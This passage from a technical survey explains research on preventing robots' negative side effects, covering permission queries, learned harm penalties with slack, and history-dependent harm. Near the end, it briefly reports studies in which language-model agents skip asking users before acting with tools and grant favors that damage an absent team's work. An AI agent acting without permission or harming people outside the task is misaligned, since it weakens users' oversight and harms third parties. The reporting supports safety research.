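Suppose the door is free to change with a probability of 0.5, and the carpet and the box with a probability of 0.6 each. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, because half the time the answer is no and no more questions are needed. Starting with the feature most likely to be free on the most promising route, which is the carpet or the box, takes 2.24.

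The researchers' first heuristic scores each feature by its expected progress on both lists. The door appears in one of the two blocking sets and in both routes, so it scores 0.5 · ½ + 0.5 · 1 = 0.75. The carpet and the box each score 0.6 · ½ + 0.4 · ½ = 0.5, so the robot correctly asks about the door.

If the door is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, the same heuristic still starts with the door and needs 2.71 questions on average. With a second heuristic that also accounts for how likely a safe policy is to exist, the agent tries to show that both the carpet and the box are locked, which takes 2.09 questions on average.

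On 6-by-6 grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both heuristics asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either heuristic needed. The second heuristic was slightly better and slightly slower than the first. On a 10-by-10 grid with 40 carpets, the researchers limited the search for dominating policies to five seconds, and the second heuristic again asked the fewest questions of the methods tested. Simpler rules did about as well only when nearly all features were likely to be free, or nearly all locked. Zhang and colleagues have not proved a limit on how far their heuristics can fall short of the best strategy, and they list this as future work.

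A simple count of questions treats them all as equally burdensome. *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns 10 units of burden to each interruption and 1 to each object the user has to check. Asking about two objects together then adds up to 12 units, while asking about them one at a time adds up to 11 if the first answer is enough and 22 if it isn't. Asking separately is less burdensome on average only if the first answer is enough at least 91% of the time.

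In tests with a real drone, the planner succeeded on all three spoken commands and asked 1.3 questions on average, compared with 2.7 for a version that asked about every uncertainty. A version that never asked succeeded on one of the three. But the drone asks questions of fact, such as which box the user means and whether an obstacle is passable. A curtain's owner may not want it touched even if the drone can pass through it.

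### What the method guarantees

If the model predicts changes correctly and the user's answers are right, the robot never enters a state in which a modeled feature has changed without permission. Shortcuts in choosing questions may make the questions less useful, but they don't weaken this guarantee, because the constraints still apply to the policy the robot finally carries out. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can be weakened by shortcuts in computing that policy.

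Like impact penalties, locks protect only what the state includes. If the box robot's state leaves out the type of floor, the robot cannot lock the rug or ask about it.

A lock, like a goal that includes "rug clean", does not prevent side effects that the model fails to predict. If the model omits the fact that wheels dirty the carpet, the robot never asks about the carpet and crosses it even if the user has locked it.

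Several other assumptions can fail in a real office:

- The user has to understand the features. Saisubramanian and colleagues call finding suitable ones largely an open problem. Someone who agrees that the robot may "change box 1" may be thinking of a small nudge.
- Permissions have to be independent. An owner may not mind either of two doors being open, but if both are open the cat can get out.
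- Features have to stay the same unless the robot changes them. If a colleague might open a locked door at any moment, and the model includes this, every policy risks a forbidden state and the program finds no solution.

### When nothing useful is allowed

Locking every unknown feature may leave the robot unable to do its job, because its actions change many things that nobody minds, and each of these needs permission. Zhang and colleagues note that even if a safe policy exists, its slowness may surprise the user.

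In this method, the robot asks a human which features it may change. In the worst case it asks about every unknown feature, which could mean dozens of questions, and then it knows whether a safe policy exists. In the seminar notice *Approaches to avoiding negative side effects*, Garriga Alonso (2018) doubted that the required human feedback was practical and pointed out that the method works only for factored MDPs with discrete states.

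If the user refuses every change the robot needs to make, the robot in the 2020 paper stops and reports that it can't reach the goal safely. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that this doesn't suit cases where people expect the agent to finish the job with as little harm as possible. Users can only allow or forbid changes to a carpet, so they can't limit the robot to dirtying one patch instead of ten. Zhang and colleagues consider finer permissions, such as moving a box only a short distance, but the number of cases to check could then grow as large as the number of states.

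Stopping is the right response if the alternative is injuring someone. If the alternative is dirtying a rug, stopping at least tells the owner that the robot's model has no way to deliver the box and keep the rug clean. The owner can then decide whether to let the rug get dirty. However, if the model has no action for rolling up the rug, the robot can "prove" that the task is impossible when a person could see an easy way to do it.

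Saisubramanian and colleagues propose two alternatives. In the first, the agent learns a penalty from feedback and is allowed some slack in its task performance to reduce harm. They acknowledge that this is unsuitable for safety-critical harm because it prioritizes the task. In the second, a person modifies the surroundings, such as by covering the rug. This doesn't require the rug to be in the robot's model and can prevent harm that no policy could avoid, but the person must be able to alter the room.

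### Whether agents ask and people pay attention

The office robot can't skip a required question, because the rule is a constraint on its plan. Agents based on language models usually have to decide for themselves when to ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on tasks such as deleting files and editing calendars. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it judged a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models followed explicitly written rules with balanced accuracy of at least 97.3%, which supports stating permissions as rules.

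The guarantee also depends on users answering carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI assistants, found that how closely people reviewed a request depended on the type of action, whether they expected it, the environment and how often they had seen similar requests. About 69% of survey respondents were less likely to grant permission to delete files. If repetition makes people less attentive, asking fewer questions could make the answers more reliable and also save time.

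Developers haven't found an easy way to reduce the burden of constant permission requests. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and examines five commercial agents. In the commercial agents, the only alternative to these requests tends to be an AI guardrail, which users can't always control.

### Constraints for things the planner can't represent

A person can sometimes protect a missing feature by describing it in terms the planner's model already includes. The box robot's model may not include rugs, but it includes positions, so an owner could tell the robot never to push the box through the cells a rug covers.

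In *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience*, Singh, Miller and Reid (2021) studied instructions of this kind. They call a plan resilient if it can cope with an event that the planner's model doesn't include. Without changing the model, the person adds constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about a whole sequence of states. Its operators express that something holds in the next state or until something else happens, and they can be used to define "always" and "at some point".

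The researchers asked 24 people to supervise simulated drones that photographed targets and visited or supplied friendly assets. In each of six tasks, participants saw a plan from an automated planner and then an update about something the plan didn't account for. In one task, fog covered certain cells, so photographs taken there would probably fail. The planner couldn't represent fog, but a participant could tell it not to photograph the target in those cells.

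Participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language. The researchers translated them into logic by hand and ran the planner again. They scored the plans with a fuller model that included the new information, giving 20 points for each goal and subtracting 1 for each action.

| New information | Original plan | Average with participants' constraints | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog over some cells | 72 | 80.9 | 83 |
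| One target friendly, one hostile and armed | 65 | 70.7 | 87 |
| Strong headwind for one drone | 76 | 85.8 | 92 |
| One drone out of service, one target friendly | 63 | 67.3 | 68 |
| Two drones low on fuel | 53 | 58.7 | 70 |
| Uncertain location of a supply | 70 | 76.9 | 80 |

The constraints raised the expected score by 10.2% on average, leaving it 8.2% below the best possible. Only 9 of the 144 responses failed to improve the plan, and one made it worse because the participant had misunderstood the update.

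Of the 144 responses, 32 gave the drones explicit commands and 112 described a property the plan should have. Descriptions leave the planner free to find something better. In the fog task, many participants' own plans had a drone photograph the target and then fly three cells to the next stop, while their constraints let the planner find a place to take the photograph only one cell from that stop. But in the task with the hostile target, participants' own plans scored higher than the ones the planner made from their constraints (73.8 against 70.7). The more descriptions participants used, the more the planner's results differed from what they had in mind, which the researchers think could reduce trust.

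The study shows that people can turn a known gap into a useful constraint, but not that they would notice the gap on their own, because the update pointed it out. Over half of the participants also had a computer science qualification, and none of them had to write any logic.

The planner treated the constraints as preferences that it could violate for a penalty, so they are weaker than Zhang and colleagues' locks. Planning with them also took longer, averaging 55 seconds instead of 0.6. An owner who wants to be sure a rug is protected would need to put a strict constraint on the cells it covers and update it whenever somebody moves the rug.

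## Learning a penalty for harm after deployment

A robot whose state includes the type of floor doesn't need an owner to list the cells a rug covers. It can learn from complaints that pushing a box over a rug is harmful, and apply this wherever a rug lies. Saisubramanian and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2020 and described it more fully in 2022. It works this way:

1. The robot collects feedback on the side effects of its actions, either from a person or by trying actions out.
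2. A program fits a penalty function R_N(s, a) to the feedback. It predicts how bad each action is in each state, including states nobody has judged.
3. The robot plans again with two objectives in strict order. The task comes first and the total penalty second, but the robot may give up task reward to lower the penalty, up to a slack δ.

Researchers call a model with ordered objectives a lexicographic MDP because the planner ranks policies the way a dictionary orders words, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. The slack lets the planner treat policies as matching when they are merely close. Keeping the objectives separate means that nobody has to decide how many minutes of pushing are worth the price of cleaning a rug. It also leaves the part of the model that handles the task unchanged since the designers tested it.

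### How much slack the robot needs

The owner can choose δ, or a program can calculate the smallest value that avoids all harm:

1. Solve the original model to find the lowest expected cost of the task.
2. Remove every action that causes a side effect and solve the model again.
3. If the robot can still complete the task, set δ to the difference between the two costs. If it can't, return infinity, because no amount of slack will avoid the harm.

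If the fastest route costs 10 and the fastest harmless one costs 13, δ is 3.

Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that this is the minimum, provided that the program has correct information about which actions are harmful and solves both models exactly. After deployment, the program may have only the learned penalty to identify those actions. Suppose the 13-unit route crosses a doormat that nobody has complained about yet, and the best route that is actually harmless takes 16 units. The program then returns 3 instead of 6, and the robot dirties the doormat.

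The minimum slack that avoids all harm can also be a poor tradeoff. If avoiding all harm took a slack of 50% of the task's cost, the algorithm would return that value even if a slack of 25% would leave an expected penalty of only 3. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that a later version could show the user several values of slack with their results, since few users will know in advance what effect a given value will have.

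### A detour that falls on one choice

The slack applies to a whole trip, but the planner has to decide in each state which actions are still allowed. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give every state the same allowance,

η = (1 − γ)δ,

where γ is the discount factor. The planner keeps an action only if it is at most η worse for the task than the best action in that state. Even if the robot loses the full η at every step forever, it loses η + γη + γ²η + … = η / (1 − γ) = δ in total.

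This protects the task, but it can rule out the detour that the slack was meant to allow. At γ = 0.95, a slack of 3 gives an allowance of 0.15. Suppose the robot comes to a fork where one branch crosses the rug and the other is harmless but costs 3 more, with no further choices on either. All 3 units count against the allowance at the fork, so the planner discards the harmless branch and the robot crosses the rug. To get an allowance of 3, the owner would have to set δ to 60, even though the whole task costs only 10.

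Spreading the loss over many choices doesn't help much on a short trip. A robot that used its full allowance at each of 13 steps would give up only 1.46 of the 3 units it is allowed to lose.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give the same formula for η and report solving their models with a lexicographic version of LAO*. Their driving results are hard to reconcile with applying the formula strictly. Slowing down for a puddle adds 1 unit at a single choice. At γ = 0.95 and 1 unit per step, the task's cost can't exceed 20. The slack was typically within 15% of that cost, so the formula would have allowed at most about 0.15 extra at each choice. Under the strict rule the car could hardly ever have slowed down for a puddle, yet its penalties fell. Perhaps it found other routes that added almost nothing to the cost, or perhaps the solver used a looser rule. Wray and colleagues note that designers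 can relax the worst-case bound in practice, but then the loss is no longer proven to stay within δ.

*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) tested this directly on two tiny grids. A robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box in a sheet, at a cost of 5 units, and its slack was exactly 5. The lexicographic planner never avoided the harm, even with perfect knowledge of it. Although the total slack was 5, the allowance in each state was only 0.05 with γ = 0.99.

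The remedy is to apply the limit once, to the expected cost of the whole trip. The planner minimizes the penalty subject to a task cost of at most 10 + δ, which makes the problem a constrained MDP. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022) give a search algorithm that solves such problems without examining every state, and note that policies based on per-state allowances can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

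As with the pavement robot's limit on slides, the best policy may choose actions at random, and the limit applies only to the average over many trips. If the slack at the fork is 1.5, the robot can take the harmless branch on half of its trips, for an average cost of 11.5 and half the expected harm. A planner that always makes the same choice would have to cross the rug every time.

### What each kind of feedback leaves out

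The quality of the learned penalty depends on the source of the feedback. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared four sources, along with an idealized one in which a person states the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions.

| Feedback | How the robot uses it | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of randomly chosen actions | Disapproved actions get a fixed penalty | A strict judge makes all harms look equal, and a lenient one hides mild harms |
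| Corrections while the robot works | Every action except the person's choice gets the penalty | Harmless alternatives look harmful |
| Demonstrations of the task | Wherever the robot would have acted differently, its action gets the penalty | Different but harmless choices look harmful, and places the person avoided have no labels |
| The robot's own exploration | It receives the penalty for whatever it does | Most of the data comes from near its usual route |

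If a person stops the robot at the edge of a rug and sends it up instead of right, the robot records left and down as harmful too, although both may lead over bare floor. Corrections also require somebody to watch the robot constantly. Demonstrations require less supervision, but they can teach the robot a route that its slack doesn't allow.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) interprets a correction more mildly, as showing only that the person's version was better than what the robot was doing. The model also allows for mistakes by assuming that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β · reward), where β measures reliability. At β = 1, someone choosing between two options whose rewards differ by 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and at β = 0 they pick at random. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal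 Preferences* (2026) also uses the timing of the correction as evidence, by comparing the robot's movements leading up to it with one another.

A robot can explore without supervision, but it can do damage in a real home, so Saisubramanian and colleagues let it explore in a simulator that assigns the penalties. This works only for harm that a designer has already anticipated.

### The box-pushing and driving experiments

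Saisubramanian and colleagues tested each problem on five maps, each a grid of 15 by 15 cells, and averaged the results over 100 trials. The penalty for pushing the box was 10 on one type of surface and 5 on another. In the driving problem, the penalty for driving through a puddle at high speed was 10 if pedestrians were nearby and 5 if not.

The penalty model was a random forest that ignored location. For the box robot, it used only two features, whether the robot was pushing the box and what surface it was on, so a complaint about one rug also applied to every other rug of that type.

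Where the robot could avoid harm, corrections needed the fewest answers. Strict approval and exact penalties greatly reduced harm after 500 answers. Lenient approval did less well because it never revealed mild harms. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always help. Raising the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated minimum tended to lower the penalty and increased the cost of the task only slightly.

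When every route crossed a harmful surface, the program returned no finite slack, so the researchers set it to 15% of the task's expected cost. Strict approval did worse in this case because it assigns the same penalty to both rugs when a robot has to cross one of them, even if crossing one is less harmful. Corrections still worked because the person could point to the least harmful action.

The researchers also tried an impact penalty that used the learned model of harm. It performed poorly, though with a perfect model it sometimes did nearly as well as an agent that knew all the penalties from the start.

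The largest budget was 7,000 answers. A person who took five seconds per answer would need almost ten hours to give that many, and about 42 minutes to give 500. The method also assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate, but Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that people are slow and make mistakes.

### Choosing where and how to ask

A robot can save its user some work by asking about states where its penalty model is most likely to be wrong. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) group states with similar features, and the robot asks about at least one state from each group. In the next round, it asks more about the groups where the answers disagreed most with its predictions. It also chooses the form of the question, taking into account how much effort an answer requires, how likely the user is to answer and how rarely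 it has used that form.

Corrections alone again reduced harm with relatively few answers. Combining two forms of feedback often worked better than using one, but the best order varied. The robot did better with demonstrations before corrections when it pushed a box past hazards, but with corrections first in a room full of vases. A designer could hardly have predicted this, which is a good argument for letting the robot choose the order as it learns.

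The next table gives the average cost of completing three of the tasks.

| Task | No knowledge of harm | Learned penalty | Full knowledge of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| City navigation, harm unavoidable | 36.1 | 49.2 | 51.4 |
| Vases, harm unavoidable | 36.0 | 63.0 | 54.5 |
| Box pushing, harm avoidable | 39.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |

The task cost rose by 36% in the city experiment and 75% in the vase experiment, though Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that their method doesn't affect the task substantially. They added the penalty to the task cost with equal weight instead of using a slack, which would have capped the increase. The people in these experiments were simulated, and user studies are still to come.

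Two papers tested related ideas with users. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot explains which feature it is unsure how to value, such as a nearby laptop, before it requests a demonstration. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot asks which of two behaviors a person prefers. In a study with 12 participants, adding explanations significantly improved what the robot had learned after ten questions. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 in a separate group who moved the robot by hand. The researchers found no evidence of extra mental effort.

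### How much harm remains

Like a bound on value loss, the slack limits how much worse the robot does its task but not how much harm it does. If the harmless branch at the fork costs 3 more and the owner allows a slack of 2, a planner that always makes the same choice will cross the rug, however large the penalty.

Harm falls to zero only if some policy avoids it within the slack, the robot has learned about every harmful action on its way, and the harm depends on features in the robot's state. *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) explicitly assumes the last condition. That condition did not hold in the version of the box problem without surface types, where the robot could not learn which pushes to avoid even with more feedback.

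If no policy can avoid the harm, people can alter the environment instead, as Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) propose in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also treats such a change as feedback, so a robot could learn from its owner moving the rug.

For serious harm, the order of the objectives should arguably be reversed. Wray and colleagues let the order depend on the state. In their example, a car can drive itself on some roads. When its driver is tired, its first objective is to use those roads, with no slack. Otherwise, travel time comes first. Rustagi's *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) extends state-dependent orderings to several agents whose actions do harm only in combination.

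Penalties have also reduced harm by agents based on language models, without eliminating it. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes agents that do each other favors, some of which damage the work of a team that isn't present. With a penalty for such damage, the share of harmful favors in scenarios designed as traps fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of requests the agents granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. An automatic check that traced errors back to the code responsible did better than the penalty, reducing harmful favors to 20.7% while the agents granted 87% of requests. Apparently the agents could find a safe way to do many of the favors once they knew what the unsafe way had broken.

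*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) aims to limit harm itself. If μₜ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, the chance of avoiding it for all T steps is μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, so a small average risk isn't enough. The agent acts alone in familiar states and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar ones. The aim is for its overall chance of catastrophe to exceed the mentor's by an amount that shrinks toward zero as T grows. But the agent judges familiarity by the distance between states. If its state leaves out the type of floor, a cell with a rug can look exactly like a bare one that the mentor has already approved.

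### Harm that depends on what came before

A penalty for each action can't represent every kind of harm. A car's owner may tolerate an occasional splash but object if the car speeds through puddles on more than a quarter of its route. No fixed penalty per splash can represent this preference, because on a 20-step route it would have to be zero for five splashes and above zero for six.

A designer could add a splash counter to the state, but this might make the planning problem too large to solve. Srivastava and colleagues learn a compact memory instead, called a finite-state controller. Their method has three steps:

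1. Collect whole trips, each labeled as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one.
2. Fit a controller with a handful of nodes. After each step of a trip, it moves from one node to another depending on a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the car is going fast and whether there is a puddle. At the end of the trip, it predicts the label.
3. Plan with states that combine the controller's node with the robot's ordinary state. The planner maximizes task reward, subject to a limit on how often each kind of side effect occurs and a limit ζ on the loss of task reward.

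To fit the controller, they use expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which nodes the controller passed through and adjusting its probabilities to match.

In the box problem, dirtying more than 25% of the rug counted as severe and anything less as mild. The researchers trained controllers on 75 trips and tested them on 305 others. A controller with four nodes predicted 67% of the labels correctly, and one with eight nodes predicted 91.4%. In the driving problem, they trained on 300 trips, and a controller with seven nodes predicted 89.3% of the labels correctly.

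The next table shows how often side effects occurred in 10,000 simulated trips with a slack of 20%. The lexicographic planner had perfect knowledge of immediate harm, and the new method allowed no harm.

| Problem | Task only | Lexicographic planner | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, any push over the rug | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| Driving, any splash | 100% | 100% | 0.05% |
| Box, severe harm over the whole trip | 95% | 95% | 0% |
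| Driving, severe harm over the whole trip | 100% | 99% | 0% |

The top two rows involve only immediate harm, which the lexicographic planner can represent, so it probably fails there because it divides the slack among states. With a slack of 15%, the new method found no solution to the box problem. A lexicographic planner always returns a policy, whereas a constrained planner can report that the owner's limits on harm and task loss are incompatible. That is useful to know, but the owner then has to relax one of the limits before the robot can work.

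The limits apply to the harm the controller predicts. An eight-node controller mislabels about one trip in twelve, and a planner looking for efficient trips could choose one that the controller wrongly labels harmless. This didn't happen in the simulations.

Discounting also loosens any limit above zero. The controller reports harm at the end of the trip, and at γ = 0.99 an event after 60 steps counts for only 55% of its probability. A 10% limit would therefore allow harm on about 18% of 60-step trips.

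A designer also has to supply the yes-or-no facts. If none of these facts is about the rug, the controller cannot track how much of the rug the robot has dirtied, no matter how many nodes the controller has.
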